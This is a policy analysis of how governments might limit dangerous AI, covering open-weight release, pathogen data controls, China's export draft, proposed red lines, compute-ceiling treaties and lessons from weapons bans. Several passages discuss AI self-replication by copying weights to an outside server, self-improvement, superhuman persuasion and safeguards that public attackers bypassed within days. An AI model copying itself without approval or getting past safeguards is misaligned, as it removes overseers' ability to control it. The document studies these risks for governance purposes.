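A rule that permitted only models without a given ability would need some way to confirm that the ability was absent. A finished model's failure on a test would be weak evidence of this, because the model might still have the ability. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might reassure rivals that its AI systems lack certain threatening abilities, and conclude that this would be extremely difficult to verify. Such abilities may emerge as a by-product of general progress, so a developer would have to suppress them actively. Rivals would also have to rule out secret models.

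The training data is better evidence, if the developer publishes it. Anyone can search Evo 2's data for the excluded viruses. This works less well for language models. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had removed. Several leading companies had also mentioned filtering their data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. An inspector would have to trust such a company's account or see its data in confidence.

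### Restricting the data instead

If an ability depends on rare data, a government could control the data and leave most models alone. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five "Biosecurity Data Levels", numbered 0 to 4. The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Each higher level would cover more hazardous information about viruses and carry tighter controls.

Scientists would send their code to secure computing environments that hold the most sensitive data, and only checked results could leave. English health researchers already work this way with patient records in a system called OpenSAFELY. A model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside these environments, so the proposal in effect bans the downloadable variant and permits the hosted one.

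More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls of this kind, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). The political setting is less favourable, because the administration wants AI development to move fast and the White House's Genesis Mission aims to speed up research by training AI systems on large scientific datasets. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes controlling the tools instead, with checks on users that depend on each tool's risk, much like the access tiers for hacking models.

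The data proposal applies to newly created data, so whatever is already public would stay public. It also assumes that laboratory measurements of what a virus does will be especially important for dangerous abilities, which it acknowledges is uncertain. Several existing models predict how well a virus will thrive from its genetic sequence alone. If future models can infer enough for dangerous abilities from permitted data, the proposal's levels will be set wrongly.

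Another objection is that access controls might slow the response to a pandemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay by a writer at the University of Virginia, examines how the levels would have worked early in that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a "significant and ongoing" outbreak. That answers most of the objection, but people may not know whether an outbreak is significant in its first weeks, when sharing is most valuable. It would be safer to exempt new outbreaks automatically and let officials restrict the data later, though by then the data would be public.

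The authors also argue that data controls could make open release easier. If outsiders cannot get the data that would restore a missing ability, a developer has less reason to withhold the weights.

### One surviving copy

Anthropic could switch off two models for everyone in June 2026 because it controlled the servers. Nobody can do that with downloaded weights, according to the first *International AI Safety Report*, which O'Brien and colleagues quote.

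Recalling released model weights is much harder than limiting the life of a weapon. The mines protocol allows ten of every 10,000 scattered anti-personnel mines to still work after 120 days, and those ten cannot produce more. If 10,000 people download a model and all but ten delete it, any of the ten can put it back online for everyone else.

A recall of weights therefore fails unless every holder deletes the file. If each of the 10,000 holders independently had a 99.99 per cent chance of deleting it, the chance that all of them would do so is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Real holders would do worse, because those who want to use the model for harm have the least reason to delete it.

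Model weights do not degrade over time, but they can become less important. An old hacking model becomes somewhat less useful to criminals as programmers fix the flaws it can find. Vaccines and better surveillance can also reduce the danger from a virus, but they take much longer to deploy than a software update.

### Looking for the timer

What would a self-destructing model look like? Developers and researchers have several partial counterparts:

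| Mechanism | What is supposed to end the use | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The developer stops answering requests | In everyday use |
| Expiring licence | The legal right to use the weights lapses | Possible now, but the file still works |
| Remote shut-off | The software stops when the developer withdraws permission | Works for sealed products, not for readable weights |
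| Hardware check | The chip refuses to run an unauthorised model | Proposed; years of development may remain |

An expiring licence would influence a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect but would not stop a criminal, so it is a rule about use. Some commercial software can be shut off remotely because it contacts its maker before it starts, but anyone who has a model's readable weights can run them with different software that skips this check.

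Hardware controls could close that gap, since every model has to run on a chip. Patell and Guest discuss "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", proposed on-chip mechanisms that could limit what AI systems do. They cite an estimate that the technology might still need "several years". Even then, chips without the mechanism would remain in use, and a model that had already leaked could run on them.

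Confidential computing, a more modest technique, already exists. It runs a program inside a protected part of a machine that even the administrator cannot read. In principle, a developer could send encrypted weights to a customer's computer and later stop supplying the key. But Bloomfield and colleagues, who consider the technique for pathogen data, note that few academic researchers have the hardware and that keeping data hidden throughout a research project may be very difficult or impossible.

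All the mechanisms that physically stop a model depend on the user never getting a readable copy, and a model restricted in this way is no longer open. A timer can disable a mine more easily because nobody in the field is trying to keep the mine working, whereas someone who holds a model's weights usually wants them to keep working and has plenty of time to remove whatever would stop them.

### China's line between a service and a transfer

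On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls that distinguish between using a model and receiving it. The draft would add 40 technologies to the country's export catalogue, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26.

The commerce ministry explained the rules for restricted models in two sets of answers to journalists. One is in 第一财经's *商务部：对于纳入限制类的人工智能技术开展海外本地化部署 属于技术出口管理范围* (2026), and the other, which deals with open-source releases, is in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Together they give this scheme:

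| How a foreign user gets the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Website, app or programming interface | Not covered |
| Light version running on the user's own device | Not covered |
| Deployment on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Covered, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Other local deployment abroad | Covered |
| New open-source release | Covered, with an automatic licence |
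| Technology already public through open release or papers | Exempt |

The test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Offering a model through a website clearly doesn't move it, because the weights stay with the company. The exemption for light versions is less consistent with this test, since a model that runs on a phone abroad has to be stored there. Presumably the ministry thinks such models are too small to matter.

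According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a model's core technology is restricted if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP of compute, has at least two trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or performs among the world's top ten. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. Of the four, only ERNIE 5.0 cannot use the public-domain exemption, because its developer never released the weights.

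The controls would therefore apply most fully to a model that its developer can still withdraw, and hardly at all to models that anyone can copy. This is sensible for weights that are already public, because they cannot be recalled. It is odder for new open releases, the one kind of transfer that nobody can undo, because they would get one of the quickest approvals. The ministry says automatic licences will let exporters proceed almost as soon as they file. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a state-affiliated account quoted in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

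This is probably because the draft has several aims. The ministry wants to prevent misuse but also to encourage open-source development, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the controls as part of China's competition with Washington. If the aim is to keep a rival from acquiring a company's secrets, there is little reason to restrict a model that the company gives to everyone.

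The draft is stricter about some hacking abilities. It would prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, but only restrict technology that uses AI to find vulnerabilities. This is close to the distinction between exploiting flaws and finding them. A general-purpose model that does both could belong on either list. Public comments closed on 15 November. Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance.

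### Whether to publish the weights

Supporters of open release first argue that it helps research. Scientists who have a model's weights can examine how it works, find its faults and adapt it to problems its developer never considered. The Arc Institute expects others to build specialised tools on Evo 2, and O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that other researchers could study the effects of leaving data out of training.

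Open weights also promote competition, because many companies can offer the same model once its weights are public. Developers around the world have turned to Chinese models as a cheaper alternative to American ones. Open weights also protect users from decisions made by a supplier or its government. In June 2026 the weekly bulletin of a Shenzhen trade office, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), listed the American ban on foreign use of two AI models alongside sanctions and other trade measures. A hospital running its own copy of an open model would not have lost access.

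Opponents answer that the same independence protects a poisoner or a thief, whom the developer can neither see nor cut off. Holding back the strongest models also doesn't help for long if open ones soon catch up. O'Brien and colleagues estimate the lag at six to twelve months.

The common argument for openness, that the dangerous information is available anyway, is good for a model that repeats textbooks but poor for one that can work out why a novice's experiment failed. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their models could give such help, and models have improved a great deal since.

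Opponents say that scientists can apply for access to a hosted model. Many could, but the developer may turn away its critics, raise its prices or retire the version that someone's study depends on. A secure research environment run by a public body would provide more dependable access, though it would still suit a funded laboratory better than a student.

Because nearly everything a model can do contributes to the benefits of openness, while the gravest risks come from a few abilities, there is a case for publishing models without those abilities, provided they stay absent. This approach is most promising for specialised models like Evo 2, where the excluded material is a fairly well-defined group of viruses. The developer of a general-purpose model could at least offer hosted access for some months before publishing the weights. It could then correct the failures users found, but would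 learn little about what people might do once they could alter the model themselves.

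## Proposed bans drawn by capability or by training compute

Evo 2's developers chose to leave human viruses out of their model. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open letter released during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to impose some limits on every developer. It urges them to agree on these international "red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a former head of the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons.

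The letter's organisers define red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". They give examples but endorse no particular list, and they leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This probably made the letter easier to sign, but it postponed the hardest part, which is defining what to prohibit.

A red line on use restricts what people may do with AI, for example by forbidding governments to give an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A red line on behaviour applies to the system itself, which must never do the forbidden thing, even if its user orders it to. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, illustrates the difference with surveillance. A ban on use would stop a city from running mass surveillance with AI, while a ban on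 behaviour would require an AI agent to refuse when a homeowner asks it to track the neighbours.

In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed possible red lines in London, at a conference called the Athens Roundtable. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* groups their ideas into seven domains:

- manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety
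- loss of human control over AI
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- hacking
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

The specific bans had notable support in the discussions but not full consensus.

### Recognising a breach

One proposed ban covers self-replication, which the OECD essay describes as an AI system "copying or improving itself without human approval". The copying part is fairly easy to test. Testers could put a model in a sealed network with its own weights and a spare server, give it a task that a second copy would help with, and watch whether it starts one. A model that does so violates the ban, but as with any capability evaluation, a model that doesn't may still be able to copy itself.

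Even for copying, the line between acceptable and unacceptable is unclear, because AI agents often start more instances of the same model to divide up a task. The essay's method is to describe a clearly acceptable case and a clearly unacceptable one, then use case studies to narrow the gap between them. Starting a helper instance on the developer's own servers would presumably be acceptable, and sending the weights to an outside server would not.

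A ban on AI systems that improve themselves or other AI systems is hard to define. Participants in London discussed an outright ban on systems that update their own weights while running. An inspector could detect such updates by comparing daily digital fingerprints of the weights, since any change to the file would change its fingerprint. But this would miss a model that writes better training code, which an engineer approves after a glance and uses to build the next model. The Future Society reports that participants thought AI systems had already begun to improve other AI systems, which makes any limit contentious.

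Another proposal would keep AI systems with "superhuman persuasion" off the market. The Future Society suggests measuring such abilities with uplift studies, which compare what people achieve alone, what they achieve with AI, and what the AI achieves by itself. Suppose a professional campaigner, a campaigner using the AI, and the AI alone each try to persuade 1,000 volunteers, and a week later 8, 10 and 12 per cent of the volunteers, respectively, have changed their minds. With groups of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between 8 and 12 per cent, so the AI would be measurably more persuasive than the professional.

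The red line discussed in London would bar an AI system that can shift beliefs "at a scale that threatens the autonomy of a large proportion of users", but it gives no figure, so it is still unclear whether a system has crossed it. It would also prevent a clinic from using such a system to persuade smokers to quit. The example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* adds that someone must be using the system to manipulate large populations, which would allow the clinic's use. But then a laboratory study could not establish a breach before release, and regulators would have to find the manipulation campaign.

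The OECD essay proposes that developers prove before release that a system will not cross a red line, just as nuclear operators must prove extremely low failure rates before they may start a reactor. It concludes that developers of large language models probably cannot prove that about their systems, because nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough and users keep finding ways around safeguards. If that is right, a strictly enforced red line on behaviour would keep nearly every current general-purpose model off the market. The essay accepts this consequence and calls for developers to invest in designs whose safety they can verify. Many governments that might sign a ban on self-replication would probably not accept keeping those models off the market.

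### What twenty jurisdictions ban

National law offers little for negotiators to build on. Schwab and colleagues surveyed the EU and 19 other jurisdictions and found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI, some in binding law and others in guidance, strategies or unpassed bills. Ninety forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the bans on use are legally binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. None of the 127 specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect.

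The subjects also match poorly. Only 54 per cent of the prohibitions fall within the Athens domains, even with weapons left out because the survey did not cover defence. The survey found only one prohibition on AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on hacking capabilities. The EU's bans on scraping facial images and on live biometric identification belong to the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in the sample, yet they fit none of the six domains on which the Global Call's workshops converged.

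Schwab and colleagues attribute the pattern to legal history. Prohibitions are common where lawmakers could add them to existing criminal or online safety law, and rare where nothing similar existed. Another reason is that officials in places without a leading developer can't inspect a model while someone is building it, though they can prosecute a person who misuses it. The sample leaves out the United States and China, whose rules would matter most for a ban on capabilities.

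Enforcement is weak even for existing bans. More than half do not specify who would detect a breach, and absolute bans are the worst in this respect, with 27 of 39 naming no means of detection. Most of the others rely on the regulated party to monitor itself.

### A ceiling on training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) try to avoid these problems in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by limiting how developers train models. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI far more intelligent than people would cause human extinction. Their draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", a capability nobody could safely test.

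They would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. A test afterwards might come too late, because the dangerous model would already exist. They therefore chose training compute as a proxy. As with the 400-gram limit of 1868, an inspector can measure it without judging anyone's intentions. The draft even treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a developer could not excuse it by claiming a harmless purpose.

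The EU and California also use compute thresholds, but crossing theirs brings duties and not a ban:

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10²² | Training needs prior approval and is monitored |
| Draft treaty | 10²³ of further training on a finished model | Banned |
| Draft treaty | 10²⁴ | Banned |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumed to pose systemic risk; duties include testing and incident reports |
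| California's 2025 law | 10²⁶ | Counts as a frontier model, with duties on catastrophic risk |

The draft's ceiling is a tenth of the EU's threshold. It is also below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which Scher and colleagues considered near the state of the art in August 2025. They estimate that developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the ceiling by then. People could keep using those models, many of which can be downloaded, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

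The EU's legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities". Training compute above a threshold only creates a presumption that it does, and officials can also designate a model below the threshold. The draft treaty makes the compute threshold itself the rule, which gives officials less to argue about but bans more models that are harmless.

To enforce its limits, the draft would require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Someone with an unmonitored set could therefore exceed the upper limit only very slowly, or by secretly linking many small sets. Training runs between the two limits would need written approval from American and Chinese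 inspectors at the site.

### How a fixed limit drifts

A compute limit weakens as algorithms improve, because developers need fewer calculations to reach the same capability. If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years a limit of *L* FLOP will allow models that would have needed *L* × *gᵗ* FLOP at the start.

If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could do what originally took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than DeepSeek used for V3. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then permit models as capable as those it was meant to prevent. To hold ability constant, officials would have to cut the limit to 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP.

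Scher and colleagues cite a faster historical rate, at which the compute needed falls to a third each year:

| Years since the limit took effect | Equivalent of 10²⁴ FLOP if needs halve each year | Equivalent if needs fall to a third each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |

At the faster rate, the gains made in the year since they published the draft would already let a developer match V3 within the limit. After a little over four years, the one-week run on 16 chips would match what 10²⁴ FLOP achieved at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

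The draft would let its technical body lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep them lower. If officials kept lowering the limits, they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider neither clearly feasible nor morally desirable. They therefore propose also banning research that makes general AI more capable, though they admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

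That ban would be much harder to verify than the limit on chips, because a data centre uses a lot of electricity while a better algorithm may fit on a few pages. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They note that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work.

Critics can fairly object that a state that tracks researchers and controls all large computers could abuse those powers. Supporters of a ban can reply that the present course is worse, because as few as one to ten people could control a superintelligence, which might give them unrivalled power. This reply is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. If superintelligence is decades away or impossible, citizens would live under surveillance for much less benefit.

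### Promising to lack an ability

A government might instead let AI advance but promise that its systems will lack certain threatening abilities. In their study of how the United States could reassure rivals, Patell and Guest point out that general progress may produce such abilities anyway. The government would therefore have to keep suppressing them in each new model.

Preventing a model from designing weapons might not be enough, because it may still make discoveries in materials or engineering that people then turn into weapons. To rule that out, the government would have to restrict much of the useful science as well.

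AI systems also help build their successors, so a model without the ability might help create one that has it. Patell and Guest discuss requiring each generation of models to assist only with successors that carry the same restriction. They warn that this would be extremely hard to engineer. They also warn that it would be dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct a model's goals, and a technique for making goals permanent could preserve bad ones.

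Those objections are strongest against a complete guarantee. Patell and Guest think that rivals who doubt whether AI could let the United States threaten their survival may need much less reassurance, and a partial limit on capabilities could help provide it.

### Deciding when to lift a limit

A compute limit also restricts useful models, so the members of an agreement need a way to relax it. Scher and colleagues want their limit to last until researchers can make superintelligence safe, which might take decades. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects governments to want a clearer exit. He proposes a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the term by two years or let the agreement end.

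The conditions for raising the limit would be difficult to write. Finke discusses an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system's safeguards, and none found an attack that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found such an attack within five days. A treaty that raised its limit after the private test would have raised it too early.

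Finke would also let a country leave at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as when a country outside the agreement is catching up. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long. The short notice may persuade hesitant governments to join, but members could never count on more than four months of restraint from one another.

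His schedule also has to account for improving algorithms. Over five years, they would effectively loosen a fixed limit 32-fold at the slower rate above and 243-fold at the faster one, without any vote. The members would need a procedure for lowering the limit as well as conditions for raising it.

Finke agrees that a direct limit on capabilities, such as self-replication or carrying out cyberattacks, would be better in principle because, unlike a proxy, it would not need to be relaxed. But nobody has yet specified levels of capability in a way that developers could not game, and governments would disagree about which abilities are too valuable to ban.

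### Allowing narrow systems and banning general ones

Some proposals would ban advanced general AI but permit narrow systems, which are built for one kind of task. The distinction matters most to those who want a permanent ban, such as Anthony Aguirre, whom Finke cites as arguing that nobody should ever develop certain levels of AI. The draft treaty would let its technical body exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it judges safe, even for training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Patients and passengers could then keep benefiting from AI without anyone building advanced general systems.

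The most serious objection is that a narrow system can still be dangerous, as a DNA model trained on human viruses might be. A system that only invented better training algorithms would also be narrow, yet it could speed progress toward superintelligence more than a chatbot would. Supporters can reply that narrowness is only one condition. The draft would ban the algorithm designer under its research rules, and a regulator could require developers to leave certain viruses out of a biology model's training data. But the regulator would then have to judge each system's subject matter, which a compute limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

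It is also hard to draw the line between narrow and general AI. A hospital's AI assistant might begin by reading scans, then learn to discuss them with patients, search the medical literature and write programs to analyse results. It would then do much of what a general model does. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model requires "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks", but does not specify how wide that range must be. Legislators elsewhere mostly avoid the question. More than two thirds of the 52 legal definitions that Schwab and colleagues collected do not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks.

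The draft provides for case-by-case exceptions instead of defining what counts as narrow. Developers would have to hand over their training code and data before a monitored run, so inspectors could see if, for example, a supposed driving system was learning from chemistry papers. This is more workable than a general definition, but it gives great discretion to an official whom either Washington or Beijing could overrule, and each government might favour its own companies' applications.

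A company could also assemble a general system from narrow models. Software that passes each request to a coding model, a chemistry model or a planning model might do most of what a banned model could, even though none of those models is general. Regulators could apply the rule to the whole system as well as to each model. They would then have to monitor how people combine models after training, which they could hardly do for models that people have downloaded.

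## What makes a partial ban hold

Negotiators who want to limit AI have few precedents in their own field, but governments have tried to limit weapons for much longer. Five countries have recently left the Mine Ban Treaty and one has left the cluster munitions convention, while the ban on blinding lasers seems to have held. Several theories try to explain why some limits last, but each is hard to reconcile with at least one case.

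### Usefulness, horror and clarity

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compare attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. They count an agreement as a success only if it restrains what states do, however many sign it.

One explanation has two parts, desirability and feasibility. A limit is desirable when a weapon's horror outweighs its military value, because governments want to keep useful weapons while denying them to their enemies. It is feasible when states can agree on a clear line, obey it in practice and check on one another, and when few states have to take part.

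Military value is the most important factor in the theory, but it does not settle every case. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than gas, yet the states that have them keep them because nothing else gives the same advantage. Gas is also useful, because it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks that make it harder to see, breathe and shoot accurately. But most governments have decided that this advantage is not worth the suffering or the risk of retaliation.

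Some limits failed partly because they were not feasible, even though governments wanted them. In the early 20th century, states tried to confine submarine attacks and air raids to certain targets. They showed restraint at first, then abandoned it when the rules proved impractical in war. Scharre and Lamberth find that bans on a whole weapon have usually lasted longer than rules allowing its use in some circumstances. Complicated rules did work in several treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, but those treaties involved only two countries and covered peacetime arsenals.

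Scharre and Lamberth admit that landmines and cluster munitions are exceptions. Both treaties forbid use "under any circumstances", but their definitions are complicated. They suspect that the drafters wanted the stigma of a complete ban and wrote the exemptions that states insisted on into the definitions.

Exploding bullets have been listed among the complete bans that largely succeeded because the rule was clear, but they fit that explanation less well than the listing suggests. The 1868 ban covered only projectiles under 400 grams, and armies departed from that limit, despite its clarity, once they wanted exploding bullets to use against aircraft. The rule that survived, against using bullets that explode inside the human body, is much harder to apply.

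Horror is also hard to measure independently of the outcome. Scharre and Lamberth concede that there is no obvious reason to condemn blinding lasers more strongly than weapons that kill. Unless someone rates a weapon's horror and usefulness before negotiations begin, the theory can explain almost any result afterwards.

### "No gas" and "some gas"

The economist Schelling (1980) offers a reason why clear lines matter. In a limited war, both sides may want some restraint but be unable to discuss it, so each has to guess which limit the other expects, knowing the other is also guessing. A limit that stands out is easier for both sides to guess, so Schelling argues that the limits must be "qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous".

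Thomas Schelling proposes a thought experiment in which people separately write down a limit on nuclear weapons and win a prize only if they all write the same one. He predicts that people who choose simple, obvious limits will find others who chose the same, and that the rest will find few or none.

Suppose two players choose among 21 limits: no weapons, or a maximum of one, two and so on up to 20. If both choose at random, they will agree about 5 per cent of the time. If each has a 70 per cent chance of choosing "none" because it stands out, and otherwise picks one of the other limits at random, they will agree about 49 per cent of the time. But with ten such players, the chance that all choose "none" is only about 3 per cent. An obvious limit helps two enemies much more than it helps a large group, which usually has to negotiate a text.

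Schelling's later book, *Arms and Influence*, applies the argument to gas (extracts appear in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, 2026). "No gas" is simple, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. The same is true of nuclear weapons, because an army allowed to use ten has no obvious reason not to use an eleventh. Breaking a rule of "none" is also dramatic, and neither side can be confident of finding another limit afterwards, so both have a reason to keep it.

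Schelling's main historical examples are the Second World War, in which the European enemies did not use gas against one another's armies, and the Korean War. In Korea the United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb across the Yalu River into China, and its opponents did not attack American bases in Japan. These cases fit his argument, but fear of retaliation, which he considers essential, might have produced the same restraint without a simple line.

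The cluster munitions convention is harder to reconcile with Schelling's view. It can exempt a shell with nine submunitions but not one with ten, and nothing makes ten an obvious place to stop. Schelling allows for this to some extent, since he accepts that negotiators with enough time and lawyers can put a line almost anywhere, and the number then stands out because it is in the text. His argument therefore applies better to unspoken restraint in wartime than to treaties negotiated in peacetime. But a treaty also has to survive wars, and an enemy that fired a shell with ten submunitions would hardly seem to have crossed a dramatic threshold.

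The theory fits the way the Mine Ban Treaty lost members. The treaty allows no anti-personnel mines for combat, so Russia's neighbours could not return to using even a few without violating it. An all-or-nothing rule is hard to weaken gradually, but a government that can no longer accept it has to abandon it completely.

### Detection and disclosure

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so the label "dual-use" explains little by itself. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) replaces it with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military versions from civilian ones. It depends on their physical features, how people develop and deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

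If the banned and permitted versions of a technology look alike, rivals need closer inspections to detect cheating. When the technology is widely used, those inspections may expose secrets unrelated to the treaty. For example, an inspector checking a civilian drone factory for armed drones might learn about a country's other military drones or a company's new power system.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
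|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | States watch from outside or restrict inspections, as with battleships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | States accept intrusive inspections, as with nuclear material | Agreements usually fail, as with anti-satellite weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea on 24 military technologies. Their best evidence comes from rockets, because the technology changed while the two main rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles but demanded inspections, since the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets had become larger and still stood on open launch pads, while missiles were in underground silos. Analysts could now tell them apart, and American negotiators stopped asking for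 inspections. Better spy satellites and a warmer political climate also helped, but a 1971 intelligence estimate attributed the change to visible differences between the rockets.

A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted to include the Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian. Inspections might have settled such disputes, but the United States feared they would reveal too much about its other space systems. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement.

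A partial ban can be hard to enforce when the same factory can make both permitted and banned goods. After the First World War, Allied inspectors in Germany had to separate machines for general use from machines for making weapons. Many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods, and one firm, Rhein-Metall, produced artillery under cover of railway work.

The theory is less helpful with blinding lasers. Vaynman and Volpe class laser weapons as easy to distinguish from civilian lasers, so governments can rely on their own intelligence gathering. But the laser protocol bans some military lasers and permits others, and a photograph of a laser on a tank does not show whether its designers meant it to blind people. A partial ban depends on how easily someone can tell the banned variant from the permitted one, and both may be weapons. A Claymore mine is plainly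 military whether a tripwire or a soldier sets it off, but the Mine Ban Treaty forbids only the tripwire version.

### What campaigns can add

Campaigners can change what governments consider acceptable, so a weapon's properties do not determine when governments act against it. Campaigners are more likely to succeed if they describe the harm simply, connect it to an existing legal rule and win over a few influential organisations and states. They also need a forum where opponents cannot block a decision.

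In the campaign against anti-personnel mines, doctors and human rights groups collected data from field hospitals, and photographs showed civilians who had lost limbs. More than a thousand organisations joined. The governments that favoured a ban then negotiated outside the CCW, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and finished in 14 months. The effort against blinding lasers was quieter. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 to persuade governments, and the harm was easy to explain because everyone can imagine losing their sight.

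Campaigners against autonomous weapons have a harder message to convey because they cannot point to a characteristic injury or a single class of weapon. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention but makes the subject sound like science fiction. A duty to keep humans in control may therefore be easier to explain and defend than a ban on a class of weapons.

Incendiary weapons are a difficult case for this explanation. They cause characteristic and horrifying burns, the pictures are famous, and both the ICRC and Human Rights Watch have worked on the subject for years. Yet a few opponents blocked even a proposal for dedicated talks in the CCW. The consensus rule explains that outcome, but not why sympathetic governments have not taken incendiary weapons to another forum, as they did with mines. A campaign's methods are also a poor guide to whether a ban will last. The mine campaign was the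 most successful of its kind, yet five governments left the treaty when they felt threatened.

### Poisons defined by their purpose

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that wide civilian use alone does not prevent a ban. Industry uses toxic chemicals on a huge scale, and many have lawful uses in farming, medicine or manufacturing, yet the convention did not fail. Vaynman and Volpe reconcile this with their theory by pointing out that only a few specialised military units handled chemical weapons. Inspectors at a chemical plant therefore learn little about a country's other forces. They can learn a company's trade secrets, however, and industry pressed for limits on the inspections.

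The 1899 ban on gas-filled projectiles defined the weapon by its physical form, and in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this gap by combining several kinds of rule.

Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons or law enforcement. The rule also covers precursors, the ingredients used to make toxic chemicals.

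Under the laser protocol, a laser is legal unless someone designed it to blind, so an accuser has to show a forbidden purpose. The chemical convention instead requires the holder to have a permitted purpose, so it covers a new poison even if no list mentions it. A government also cannot avoid the ban by storing the poison and the empty shells in separate buildings, because each component counts as a chemical weapon by itself, according to OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*.

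**Quantities.** Permitted chemicals must also be of "types and quantities" consistent with their purpose. Whether a stockpile is allowed therefore depends partly on its size, not only on its owner's intentions. If a laboratory says it keeps a nerve agent to test gas masks, a few grams would fit that explanation, but two tonnes would not.

The convention also sets numerical limits for production plants. Equipment for making the most dangerous chemicals generally counts as a weapons production facility, but plants that can make less than one tonne a year are exempt. This limit applies to capacity, so an owner cannot qualify by running a large plant slowly. Another exception covers unavoidable by-products of lawful work, up to 3 per cent of the total product, if the plant is subject to declaration and inspection. A plant making 500 tonnes in total could therefore produce up to 15 tonnes of such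 a by-product.

Inspectors can learn much less from the quantity of a chemical when it has large civilian uses. Chlorine is a choking agent, but a waterworks may need tonnes of it. An inspector could not tell from a full tank whether someone planned to divert a few cylinders.

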